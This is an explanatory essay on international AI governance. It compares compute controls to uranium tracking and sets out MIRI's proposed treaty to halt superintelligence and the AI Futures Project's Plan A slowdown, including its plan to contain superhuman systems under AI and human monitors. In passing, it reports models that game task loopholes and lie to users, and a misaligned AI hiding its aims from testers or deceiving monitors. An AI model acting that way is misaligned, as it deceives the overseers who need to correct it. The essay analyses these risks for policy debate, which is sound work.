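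Supporters of chip controls often compare chips to uranium. Both pass through long, expensive processes that inspectors can monitor, and states have tracked uranium for decades. Heim and colleagues partly credit this tracking for the fact that no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making AI chips have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59.

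Critics of strict compute controls answer that the comparison with uranium ignores the people who use the product. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can follow it from the mine to the reactor without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose. The same rack can help design a medicine or a weapon, so the controller has to watch the users to tell the difference. The critics know of no technique that would detect only the dangerous uses and leave the rest private. They conclude that strict compute control could help make an authoritarian society permanent, especially if a government adopts it while democracy is already weakening, and that it may therefore create more risk than it removes.

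The force of this objection depends on what the controller restricts. To enforce a cap on very large training runs, inspectors mainly need to know how many chips are working together, for how long, and whether they are training a model. They don't need to see individual conversations with chatbots. Heim and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. New hardware might even let a regulator learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. Nuclear inspectors have developed something similar, called information barriers, to check a warhead without learning its design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, argues that better engineering alone cannot remove the conflict between control and privacy.

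A controller that restricts inference would find surveillance much harder to avoid than one that only caps training. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask similar questions and use the same chips for the same few seconds, so a controller could tell them apart only by looking at the content of their conversations. The uranium objection is therefore much stronger against the IOCCR, which would monitor how its members use AI, than against a cap on training.

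A cap on training becomes harder to enforce as training grows more efficient, however. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to kill everyone. A run at this limit now takes about eighty H100s a year. If training efficiency triples every year, as they also assume, then after four years a single H100 could achieve the same result in a year. Eventually home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and do not think anyone should.

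They propose stopping the research that produces the gains. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, and governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This would spare the owners of home computers by placing a much smaller group under closer watch. It would intrude on the researchers more than anything in the uranium comparison does.

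Finished models pose a further problem with no close nuclear parallel. Knowing how a bomb works is of little use without uranium, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can skip the enormous cost of training it. A controller could forbid companies to release new weights, as Plan A would, but deleting the copies people already have would mean searching their computers, which Plan A does not propose.

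### What each side compares

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the powers their halt requires. They reply that abuse of power is a greater danger on the present course. A private company, perhaps working with some government agencies, would probably build superintelligence first, with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would keep anyone from having that power until better institutions were ready. They add that much of their proposal has a precedent, since the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

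This is a good reply to someone who thinks people will stay about as free as they are now if governments don't control chips. It compares a monitored world without superintelligence to an unmonitored world in which a few people own one. Critics of strict controls instead compare a near-certain concentration of power today to an AI catastrophe whose probability they think many advocates of control exaggerate.

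A simple inequality shows where they differ. Let p₀ be the probability of an AI takeover without controls and p₁ the probability with them. Let q₀ and q₁ be the corresponding probabilities of a lasting dictatorship, and let r be how bad the dictatorship would be compared with the takeover. Ignoring all other costs and benefits, controls are worth having if

p₀ − p₁ > r(q₁ − q₀)

Suppose controls cut the chance of takeover from 10% to 4% but raise the chance of dictatorship from 5% to 8%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the controls are worthwhile, because they remove six percentage points of risk and add three. If dictatorship is three times as bad as takeover, they are not, because the three added points count as nine. Some critics think permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction because of the suffering it might involve. Scher and colleagues believe that controls would lower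 the chance of dictatorship too, which would make them worthwhile however the two outcomes compare. The main disagreement is therefore over whether strict controls make dictatorship more or less likely, and past technologies offer limited evidence on that.

MIRI's argument defends a controller that forbids superintelligence but doesn't support one that builds it. Aschenbrenner's national project, or a consortium like MAGIC if its research succeeded, could leave a similarly small group in charge with no rival companies to expose them. MIRI's case for a halt, however, rests mostly on the risk of extinction. The one to ten people would be in control only if alignment worked, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to achieve that.

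Even a controller that only forbids development could gain power in two ways. It could use existing models for surveillance, since they can already read and sort far more messages than any police force. It would also be in a strong position when the halt ended. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting restrictions, and whoever ran that project would already have the chips.

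### Restraints on a controller

A controller may later drop the restraints it accepts at the start. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is It Actually a Deal?* argues that every plan for safe AI without concentrated power has a variant that differs only in letting the people who carry it out keep the power, and that those people will always prefer the variant. A Plan A author replied that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democratic, are far better than one dictator. This is true, and it suggests that a restraint is likely to last if dropping it would hurt someone strong enough to object. Forethought similarly argues that the checks on a single project would be a matter of policy, while companies with rivals have to serve the public to survive.

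Keeping compute controls narrow mainly protects the controller's opponents from losing their compute. Heim and colleagues would reserve controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards. They also propose legislation to limit which controls a regulator may impose and what information it may demand, along with judicial review, inspectors general and whistleblower protection. A newspaper that was denied chips could then go to court, where the controller would have to show that a catastrophe was at stake. This remedy works only if the government obeys the judges. It also does little to stop a controller from using its own models to replace soldiers and officials, because the controller needs no permit for chips it already has.

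Excluding small-scale compute keeps the controller away from home computers and leaves its critics some computing power to use. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where some of Heim's co-authors work, gives a PlayStation and a small academic cluster as examples of what to exclude. In early 2024, renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost at least $100 million, which no ordinary user would spend. The exclusion does not protect the privacy of people who use AI in large data centres, and it becomes riskier as small machines grow more capable. The essay on Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, the plan's options would include capping sales or redesigning the chips so that they could not train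 AI.

Privacy protection addresses only surveillance. A controller that learns only whether a computation is lawful cannot read a campaign's strategy, but it can still refuse the campaign more chips. Governments would also find this protection easy to drop, since the people harmed would be scattered and might never find out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends open standards for how chips report on themselves, which would at least let outsiders check what the chips are designed to reveal.

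Requiring several parties' consent makes it harder for one member to seize the controller, and each government has a strong reason to defend the rule because it would lose influence without it. The rule works best when the parties also hold something physical, such as part of a decryption key or the data centres on their own soil. It doesn't protect outsiders from members acting together, or citizens from their own government. It also has to specify which decisions need consent. Requiring every member's agreement to start a training run lets any member block research it dislikes, while requiring it to stop a run lets one reckless government keep the run going. Protecting opponents from losing compute would mean requiring wide agreement to cut anyone off, but the IOCCR would let a minority do so to allow quick action in an emergency.

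Expiry dates are meant to stop temporary powers from becoming permanent. Forethought recommends an explicitly interim arrangement for any AGI project, because people will be able to design a better one later, with more thought and help from AI. An expiry date works only if someone can enforce it when it arrives. The United States accepted a smaller vote in Intelsat in 1973, when its partners owned ground stations that the network needed and satellites gave no country the means to rule the others. MacAskill's interim terms could last up to five years after AGI. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might by then be strong enough to ignore the deadline. To prevent entrenched power, the date would therefore have to fall before AGI, while courts and other governments could still enforce it.

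## The case for an international halt

An international halt would postpone the question of who should hold superintelligence, because nobody could lawfully build it. Proponents argue that nobody yet knows how to align a system much more capable than people, and that a misaligned one could disempower or kill everyone, whichever country built it. They conclude that no one should build such a system until someone can do so safely. Scher and colleagues accept that advanced AI might also cause mass unemployment, war or extreme concentrations of power, but they think humanity would probably survive those.

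Scher and colleagues' pessimism about alignment starts from how developers make AI. Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, and engineers can't inspect its weights to learn why it made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a goal. Developers have also failed at easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers try to block, and models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. The researchers expect much harder problems to appear only in more capable systems, when people may be unable to recover from a failure.

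Some of this evidence supports the case for a halt better than the rest. A model that gives a user a forbidden answer is still doing what someone asked, so it mainly shows how hard it is to prevent misuse. A model that exploits a loophole is pursuing a high score instead of what its developers wanted, which is closer to the failure that Scher and colleagues fear. Neither shows that superintelligence would kill everyone, but their argument doesn't depend on certainty. They think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, since governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone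 who agrees with the majority, who put the chance lower, could still favour a halt but would have to weigh its drawbacks more carefully.

A halt by only the most cautious countries would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the existing frontier, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares these periods with the couple of months that American companies might have to solve every safety problem under plans to race ahead of China. MIRI, where Scher works, has compared four ways the world might respond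 to advanced AI. Its *Summary* (2026) endorses only one, in which governments build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably use it for a long halt.

### From a compute cap to a full agreement

The current designs go back to a short treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Miotti proposed that states ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected them to lower as algorithms improved. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, which people were already using. Miotti left it to later negotiations to create an enforcement agency.

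The agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 keeps the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but lets people go on using models that already exist. In debates over the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a halt of this kind often goes by the name Plan S. It has three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP on a new model needs approval first, and inspectors monitor the run.

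Suppose a company wants to train a model to read medical scans, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It must first submit its code, give supervised access to its data, and estimate the total compute. One American and one Chinese inspector must then each approve the run in writing at the data centre. They check that it uses only techniques on an approved list, and they can demand changes. An international technical body can examine the partly trained model and stop the run if its abilities look worrying. Because the application is medical, the body could decide in advance that such runs will normally be approved, or even allow one above the limit.

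The agreement also requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. People with smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

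The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. (This assumes a faster, less precise number format than the earlier estimates used. With that earlier format, reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years.) A group with unmonitored chips could therefore break the rules on approval fairly easily, but would struggle to train a forbidden model. The chip limits are less effective at preventing further training of existing models. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would reach the 10²³ limit on such training in about ten weeks, and anyone can download the weights of some very capable models.

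### How low the limits are

The ban would apply to models far less capable than today's best. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit costs around a million dollars. It lists two models just above the limit, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4.

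| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Under 10²³ | Less than 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| GPT-4 | Over 10²⁵ | More than 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 940 |

One objection to MIRI's limit is that people have already used models trained with hundreds of times more compute without a catastrophe. MIRI agrees that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It would prefer to limit abilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas they can calculate the compute beforehand. Scaling laws can predict a model's score on its training objective, but nobody can reliably tell from that score whether the model could, say, run an AI laboratory. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards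 a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

The limit also allows for progress before an agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined would happen one to two years after it published the draft. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. That would put it above DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The limit is therefore less severe than it looks in the table, though still far below the frontier. MIRI does not insist on the number and expects negotiators to revisit it.

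### Who would run it

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that inspired the agreement. The draft would have created an international agency under a council of fifteen states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members from around the world. Most decisions would have needed only a majority.

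In the November version, only the United States and China would sit on the council, though they could invite others later. Both would have to agree to every new policy, and either could veto the technical body's actions. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and keeps the agreement easy to modify. Each government would check compliance through its own intelligence services. Other members of the agreement could attend some discussions and recommend amendments, but would have no vote.

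The double veto makes it hard for one government to weaken the limits under commercial pressure, but tightening them is just as hard. The head of the technical body could lower the training limit in an emergency, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments accepted it. Better algorithms keep making a fixed limit less protective, so either government could weaken the halt by refusing to update it.

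A state that suspected a violation could demand an explanation, due within five days. The council could then order closer monitoring, require the offender to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a facility if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence there, whether or not the host country had joined. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat ended, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each attack afterwards, but its decisions would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could presumably block a finding against its own strike.

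Scher and colleagues include these powers because they think any state that understood the danger would act anyway, and that rules agreed in advance would make war less likely. They cite the Stuxnet computer program, which sabotaged Iran's centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These examples show that states will attack a programme they fear, but they are weaker evidence for what would happen if the suspected offender were China or the United States, since neither has ever bombed the other's nuclear facilities.

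### Getting in and getting out

MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but they sketched one way the two countries might get there. The countries would start by jointly promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways to check them. The full agreement would take effect only after that, and other countries would join along the way.

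Most of the early steps would be useful even if no halt followed. A government that wanted only a slowdown, or had not decided what it wanted, would still benefit from knowing where the chips are and having a contact in Beijing or Washington. The hard step is moving from exchanging information to accepting limits, and for that the sketch offers little more than the hope that a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the risks will create the political will.

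The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting its limits:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Governments can prevent misuse and stop dangerous systems from spreading.
- A cautious development project exists, under global monitoring.

Governments could add their own conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power. Miotti's draft had a single condition, compelling evidence that the international agency could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

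None of these conditions is precise enough to settle a dispute. Negotiators would have to decide how many years of success are enough and how many dissenters would rule out expert agreement. Because both governments would have to approve any change, either could also prolong the halt after the other was satisfied. This is a sensible default for someone who thinks a premature restart could kill everyone, but a serious flaw for someone who mainly fears a permanent halt.

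### Why the agreement bans some research

Better algorithms would gradually defeat a cap on compute alone. Suppose that 16 H100s are just too few to train a dangerous model today, and that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. The number of unmonitored chips that would give the same protection after t years is then

N = 16 / 3ᵗ

The limit would have to fall to about 5 H100 chips after one year, about 2 after two years, and less than one after two and a half years.

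The threefold rate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and it may be too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an earlier model fell between 16-fold and 60-fold each year. The 16-chip limit would then have to fall to a single chip within a year at the lower rate, or within about eight months at the higher one. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* considers the lower part of the range reasonable as a measure of how fast the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls, but thinks it overstates progress in algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, though different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor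 of ten.

Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another such discovery might give inspectors little warning. Someone might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

For these reasons, the agreement would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which must stop. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

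The faster progress is, the stronger the case for a ban, but the more effective the ban has to be. If the compute needed would naturally fall sixteenfold a year and a ban halved the pace, it would still fall fourfold a year, faster than the threefold fall that Scher and colleagues use to justify the ban. A partly successful ban would keep limits useful for perhaps a few years, but not for decades.

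Drawing the line would also be difficult. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data rather than from new algorithms, so a rule that covered only algorithms could miss the main cause. MIRI's draft does count selecting and generating data among training methods. But cleaning up medical records to train a better diagnostic model is quite similar to cleaning up web pages to train a better chatbot. The draft leaves such cases to the technical body, and MIRI describes its later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), as early work.

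### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would give up useful abilities, surrender the American lead in AI, expose some secrets to inspectors and cost industry and investors a great deal. They try to limit the loss by letting people keep the models they have. A stricter plan would destroy the world's AI chips, and a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its supply. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they think inspectors can monitor the chips, and because existing AI is valuable.

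A halt would also delay the benefits of more capable AI. Someone who expects it to cure major diseases will measure a twenty-year delay in lives lost, a number that Scher and colleagues don't try to estimate. They reply that the cures are worth little if the system that finds them kills everyone. This is persuasive if the risk is 10% and a halt would remove most of it, but less so if the risk is 1%, or if a five-year halt would remove nearly as much of it as a fifty-year one. They admit that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could last for decades, mainly because nobody can tell in advance how long alignment will take.

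The limits on inquiry bother even the people who propose them. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a reply to readers on the book's website, acknowledges that something would be lost if individuals could own no more than eight unmonitored H100s, half the agreement's limit. Exceeding eight would take nine chips, which would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few people. The reply argues that hampering a few interesting projects with too low a limit is a smaller harm than killing everyone with too high a one.

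That argument works better for chips than for ideas. Researchers can rent time on a monitored cluster, but they have no substitute for a paper they are barred from publishing. The United States has restricted ideas before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. It remains unclear whether this is constitutional, because when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, it dropped the case in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule. MIRI has studied the First Amendment lawsuits that restrictions on AI research might face. Nuclear secrecy also began when most of the experts worked for governments, whereas AI expertise is already spread across companies and universities, and much of it is in print.

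Many people who take the risk seriously would rather prepare now and stop only if necessary. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Scher and colleagues argue, however, that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the right moment may miss it. Waiting also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026), another MIRI paper, adds that governments might lose the ability to restrain AI altogether if someone released a catastrophically dangerous model.

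Their most important reason is that a halt only has to prevent new training as long as no existing model is dangerous. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe or do AI research largely by itself, governments also have to control inference, meaning what people do with the model, which is much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were probably not capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement looks doubtful at the end of 2026, now that METR has concluded that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A halt that began today under the 2025 draft would leave current models running on the world's existing chips, where they could help people look for the algorithms that the agreement bans. This strengthens the argument against waiting, but it also means that the draft would need tighter controls on inference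 than planned and would lose some of its advantage over more intrusive schemes.

### A halt also centralises

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay broadly sympathetic to restraint, lists concentration of power among its main concerns about international limits on AI. MIRI's agreement gives some reason for that concern. Two governments would know where nearly all the large clusters were and what their owners used them for. They could order chips moved into fewer buildings, limit how many the world made each year, and require any that inspectors could not check to be switched off. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members.

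This is central oversight, but the council would not allocate compute, as a single controller like the IOCCR would. A company that wanted more compute would have to ask the IOCCR for it. Under MIRI's agreement, companies would keep their chips and could run any existing model for any customer without asking, provided they did not use it for prohibited training or research. The council would have no AI laboratory of its own, and it could not give one newspaper's chips to another. It could still harm a newspaper by declaring that inspectors could not check its data centre, but either the American or the Chinese government could veto the order.

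The difference would be smaller if the agreement had to stop existing models from doing AI research, because inspectors would then need to know something about what people were using those models for. It would also be smaller if governments ended the halt by restarting development in a single monitored project.

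## The case for a verified slowdown

Some people who fear superintelligence would rather let AI advance slowly, under inspection, than stop it. They doubt that a halt would last, and they want more capable AI to help with safety research. The most detailed plan of this kind is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. The group's announcement of the plan, *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A's scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the plan's other main aims as more openness from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries.

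### Why not stop completely?

Plan A argues that a halt would be much better than a race but predicts that it would collapse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points to the record of arms control. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

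One of the plan's authors puts the chance that an international deal would dissolve or lose much of its force within five years at 35–40%, with wide uncertainty. If that risk stayed constant, the chance that a deal would still be working after t years would be

S(t) = (1 − q)^(t/5)

where q is the five-year risk. A halt meant to last twenty years would have a 13–18% chance of surviving intact. A ten-year slowdown would have a 36–42% chance, so on these numbers Plan A itself would probably fail before 2040. The author expects a slowdown to be somewhat sturdier than a halt, because better AI could help people build technology that stabilises the deal, but is not confident of this.

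The choice therefore depends a good deal on what the world would have gained by the time the deal broke down. If the deal lasted three years, a halt would have given researchers three more years with the AI systems they started with, while Plan A would also have given them better systems to study and to use for alignment work.

That help matters because Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, doubts that people could solve alignment alone in the time available. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he argues that a few months would not be enough, since a capable, misaligned AI system might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, and ordinary testing would then miss the failure. Developers might also have to stop several times and retrain a model with a different design. He thinks even ten years would probably be too short for human researchers, but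 that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might manage it in a few years.

The difficulty is getting trustworthy AI researchers before anyone has solved alignment. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest answer would probably be to stop building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. Soares still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future anyone has written down, and thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades governments to halt development instead.

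A halt is also easier to get right. Officials enforcing one have to establish whether anyone is training a forbidden model. Under a slowdown, they also have to judge, year after year, whether the next model is safe enough, and one bad judgement could be fatal. The team behind Plan A accepts this, and one member wrote in the AI Futures Project's discussion of *AI 2040* with readers that a halt "might even be better than Plan A". The team's preferred halt would last at least three to five years, after which development would resume more slowly than under Plan A. That is fairly close to Plan A with a longer initial stop, and very different from MIRI's open-ended agreement.

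They also don't want the slowdown to last too long. Astral Codex Ten gives three further reasons for finishing within a decade or two. A covert project using the few chips inspectors missed would eventually become dangerous, better algorithms would make dangerous training possible on a university's computers, and pandemics or nuclear war might strike while the world waited for AI that could help prevent them.

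### How Plan A would work

The scenario assumes the United States makes wise choices, while China does whatever plausibly serves its interests. After an American election dominated by AI, the two governments strike a deal in 2029. Each declares its compute, and together they trace existing chips through sales records and take control of the supply of new ones. They then move nearly all the chips into licensed data centres that each side's inspectors can visit. The AI Futures Project estimates this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take a year or two to prepare.

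Meanwhile, all new training stops for about six months. Data centres keep running finished models, so customers lose little, and inspectors only have to check that nobody is training. The pause gives negotiators time to agree on the rules for resuming training.

When training resumes, companies would have to publish their research methods. The preferred arrangement separates data centres that train models from those that only run them, though technology companies would still own both. In the training centres, almost all code, experiments and records of AI systems' reasoning would be open to the public. Anyone could buy computing time there and test a partly trained model, with the same access as the company's own researchers. The weights and some of the training data would stay secret, to prevent covert projects and criminals from running the model.

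To make the weights hard to steal, the plan would limit the data leaving a training centre to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that left. But at that speed, a thief with the whole connection could copy a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, in under twelve days. Astral Codex Ten says theft over the network would take decades, which would be true only if models had grown to hundreds of terabytes or the public record limited a thief to a small part of the traffic.

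From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, train models up to the ceiling and sell access worldwide. Other countries accept the rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Because everyone can read the leading companies' methods and nobody may go above the ceiling, companies in several countries catch up.

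Under the proposed slowdown, the ceiling on AI capabilities would stop rising in the mid-2030s, at the level of systems that outperform the best human experts and cost less. These systems would work inside guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries would watch them and human monitors would review anything suspicious. Guards would search people entering and leaving. With these measures, safety would not depend on the systems being fully aligned. The ceiling would stay at this level because the measures are not expected to contain a superintelligence.

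Researchers would then use the contained systems to work on alignment. Once they were very confident of the result, perhaps around 2040, governments would give aligned AI a few critical powers, such as a veto on launching nuclear weapons, and leave ordinary policy to people. Superintelligence would come after that. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could continue indefinitely.

The plan slows the improvement of algorithms much more than the building of data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that the extra chips would speed up any race that followed a breakdown of the deal. The proposed safeguard is to destroy each side's new data centres if the deal fails.

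Change would still be fast during this slowdown. In the scenario, economic output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but defends it on the ground that every alternative is worse.

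### Spreading power instead of pooling it

Plan A would address the danger of concentrated power by letting many companies have the most advanced AI and the knowledge of how to build it, relying on the ceiling to keep the technology safe. MAGIC or a national project would instead protect both by keeping them in very few hands. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country under Plan A would regulate its own companies and check what companies elsewhere were doing, with no global regulator.

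Suppose a president secretly orders an AI company to train a model that favours the ruling party. Under Plan A, Chinese inspectors, rival companies and journalists could search the published training records. Plan A predicts that this would practically end the threat of secret loyalties unless the American and Chinese governments colluded. That may be a little optimistic, since some training data would stay unpublished, and that is the obvious place to hide such a loyalty. Even so, an official would have to deceive far more people than under a single controller.

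Requiring companies to publish their methods should also weaken their motive to race. Many researchers want AI systems to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can monitor it. A company might still develop a faster method that made the reasoning unreadable, because it feared that a competitor would do so first. If it had to publish the method immediately, it would give up the safety benefit for an advantage that its competitors would share.

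One reader objected that free publication is how AI advanced so quickly. Google's researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. This reader would punish researchers for passing on new methods, and would permanently station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The authors replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that under the first reader's proposal, both governments would know any very efficient way to build superintelligence, and either could use it in secret.

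Openness has drawbacks. The authors estimate, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects if companies published their methods, compared with 47% if researchers worked behind a security barrier and released edited reports, and 14% if researchers could not leave the site or communicate with anyone outside. They accept the extra leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. They also concede that if companies had to publish every result, they might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

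The spread of power has a limit too. Many companies could build AI up to the ceiling, but Washington and Beijing would decide the most important question, where to set that ceiling, and they would have to agree. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

### When the two governments disagree

The essay that criticised Plan A's privacy rules also objects that the plan is incomplete. Plan A sets out in detail how the two governments would see each other's compute and how each could destroy the other's, but it has very little on how they would decide what to allow.

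Suppose a Chinese company publishes a new training method. American officials think it will produce models that deceive their monitors, and Chinese officials think it is safe. Both sides can read the code, so they agree on the facts, but the plan has no court or voting rule to settle the dispute. In a similar dispute in the scenario, the outcome depends on whether most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider the practice unsafe. The critic thinks states sign agreements largely to avoid such contests, and cites the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes.

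The gap might also put governments off signing. A Chinese leader would be exposing a growing share of the economy to destruction by a rival, and would want to know what would stop a disagreement from leading to that. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. But the signal that AI development has become dangerous might be a split among experts, which either government could interpret as it liked. The critic doubts the gap would be easy to fill, because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

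Kokotajlo's team replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. They think research transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two had been close to enemies, and the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project, but their staffs were constantly in touch about supplies and invasions. Under Plan A, hundreds of officials on each side would likewise be in constant contact.

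The wartime alliance is a reasonable precedent for cooperation without trust, but it had an obvious common enemy and broke down soon after that enemy surrendered. A simple default rule would partly answer the objection. If the ceiling rose only when both governments agreed, a deadlock would leave it unchanged, much as the double veto in MIRI's agreement leaves existing limits in place. The rule would not help with a dispute over a method that companies were already using below the ceiling. In that case, the parties would have to choose between letting either government forbid a practice, which invites obstruction, and requiring both to forbid it, which protects whoever is being reckless.

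### Starting with one country

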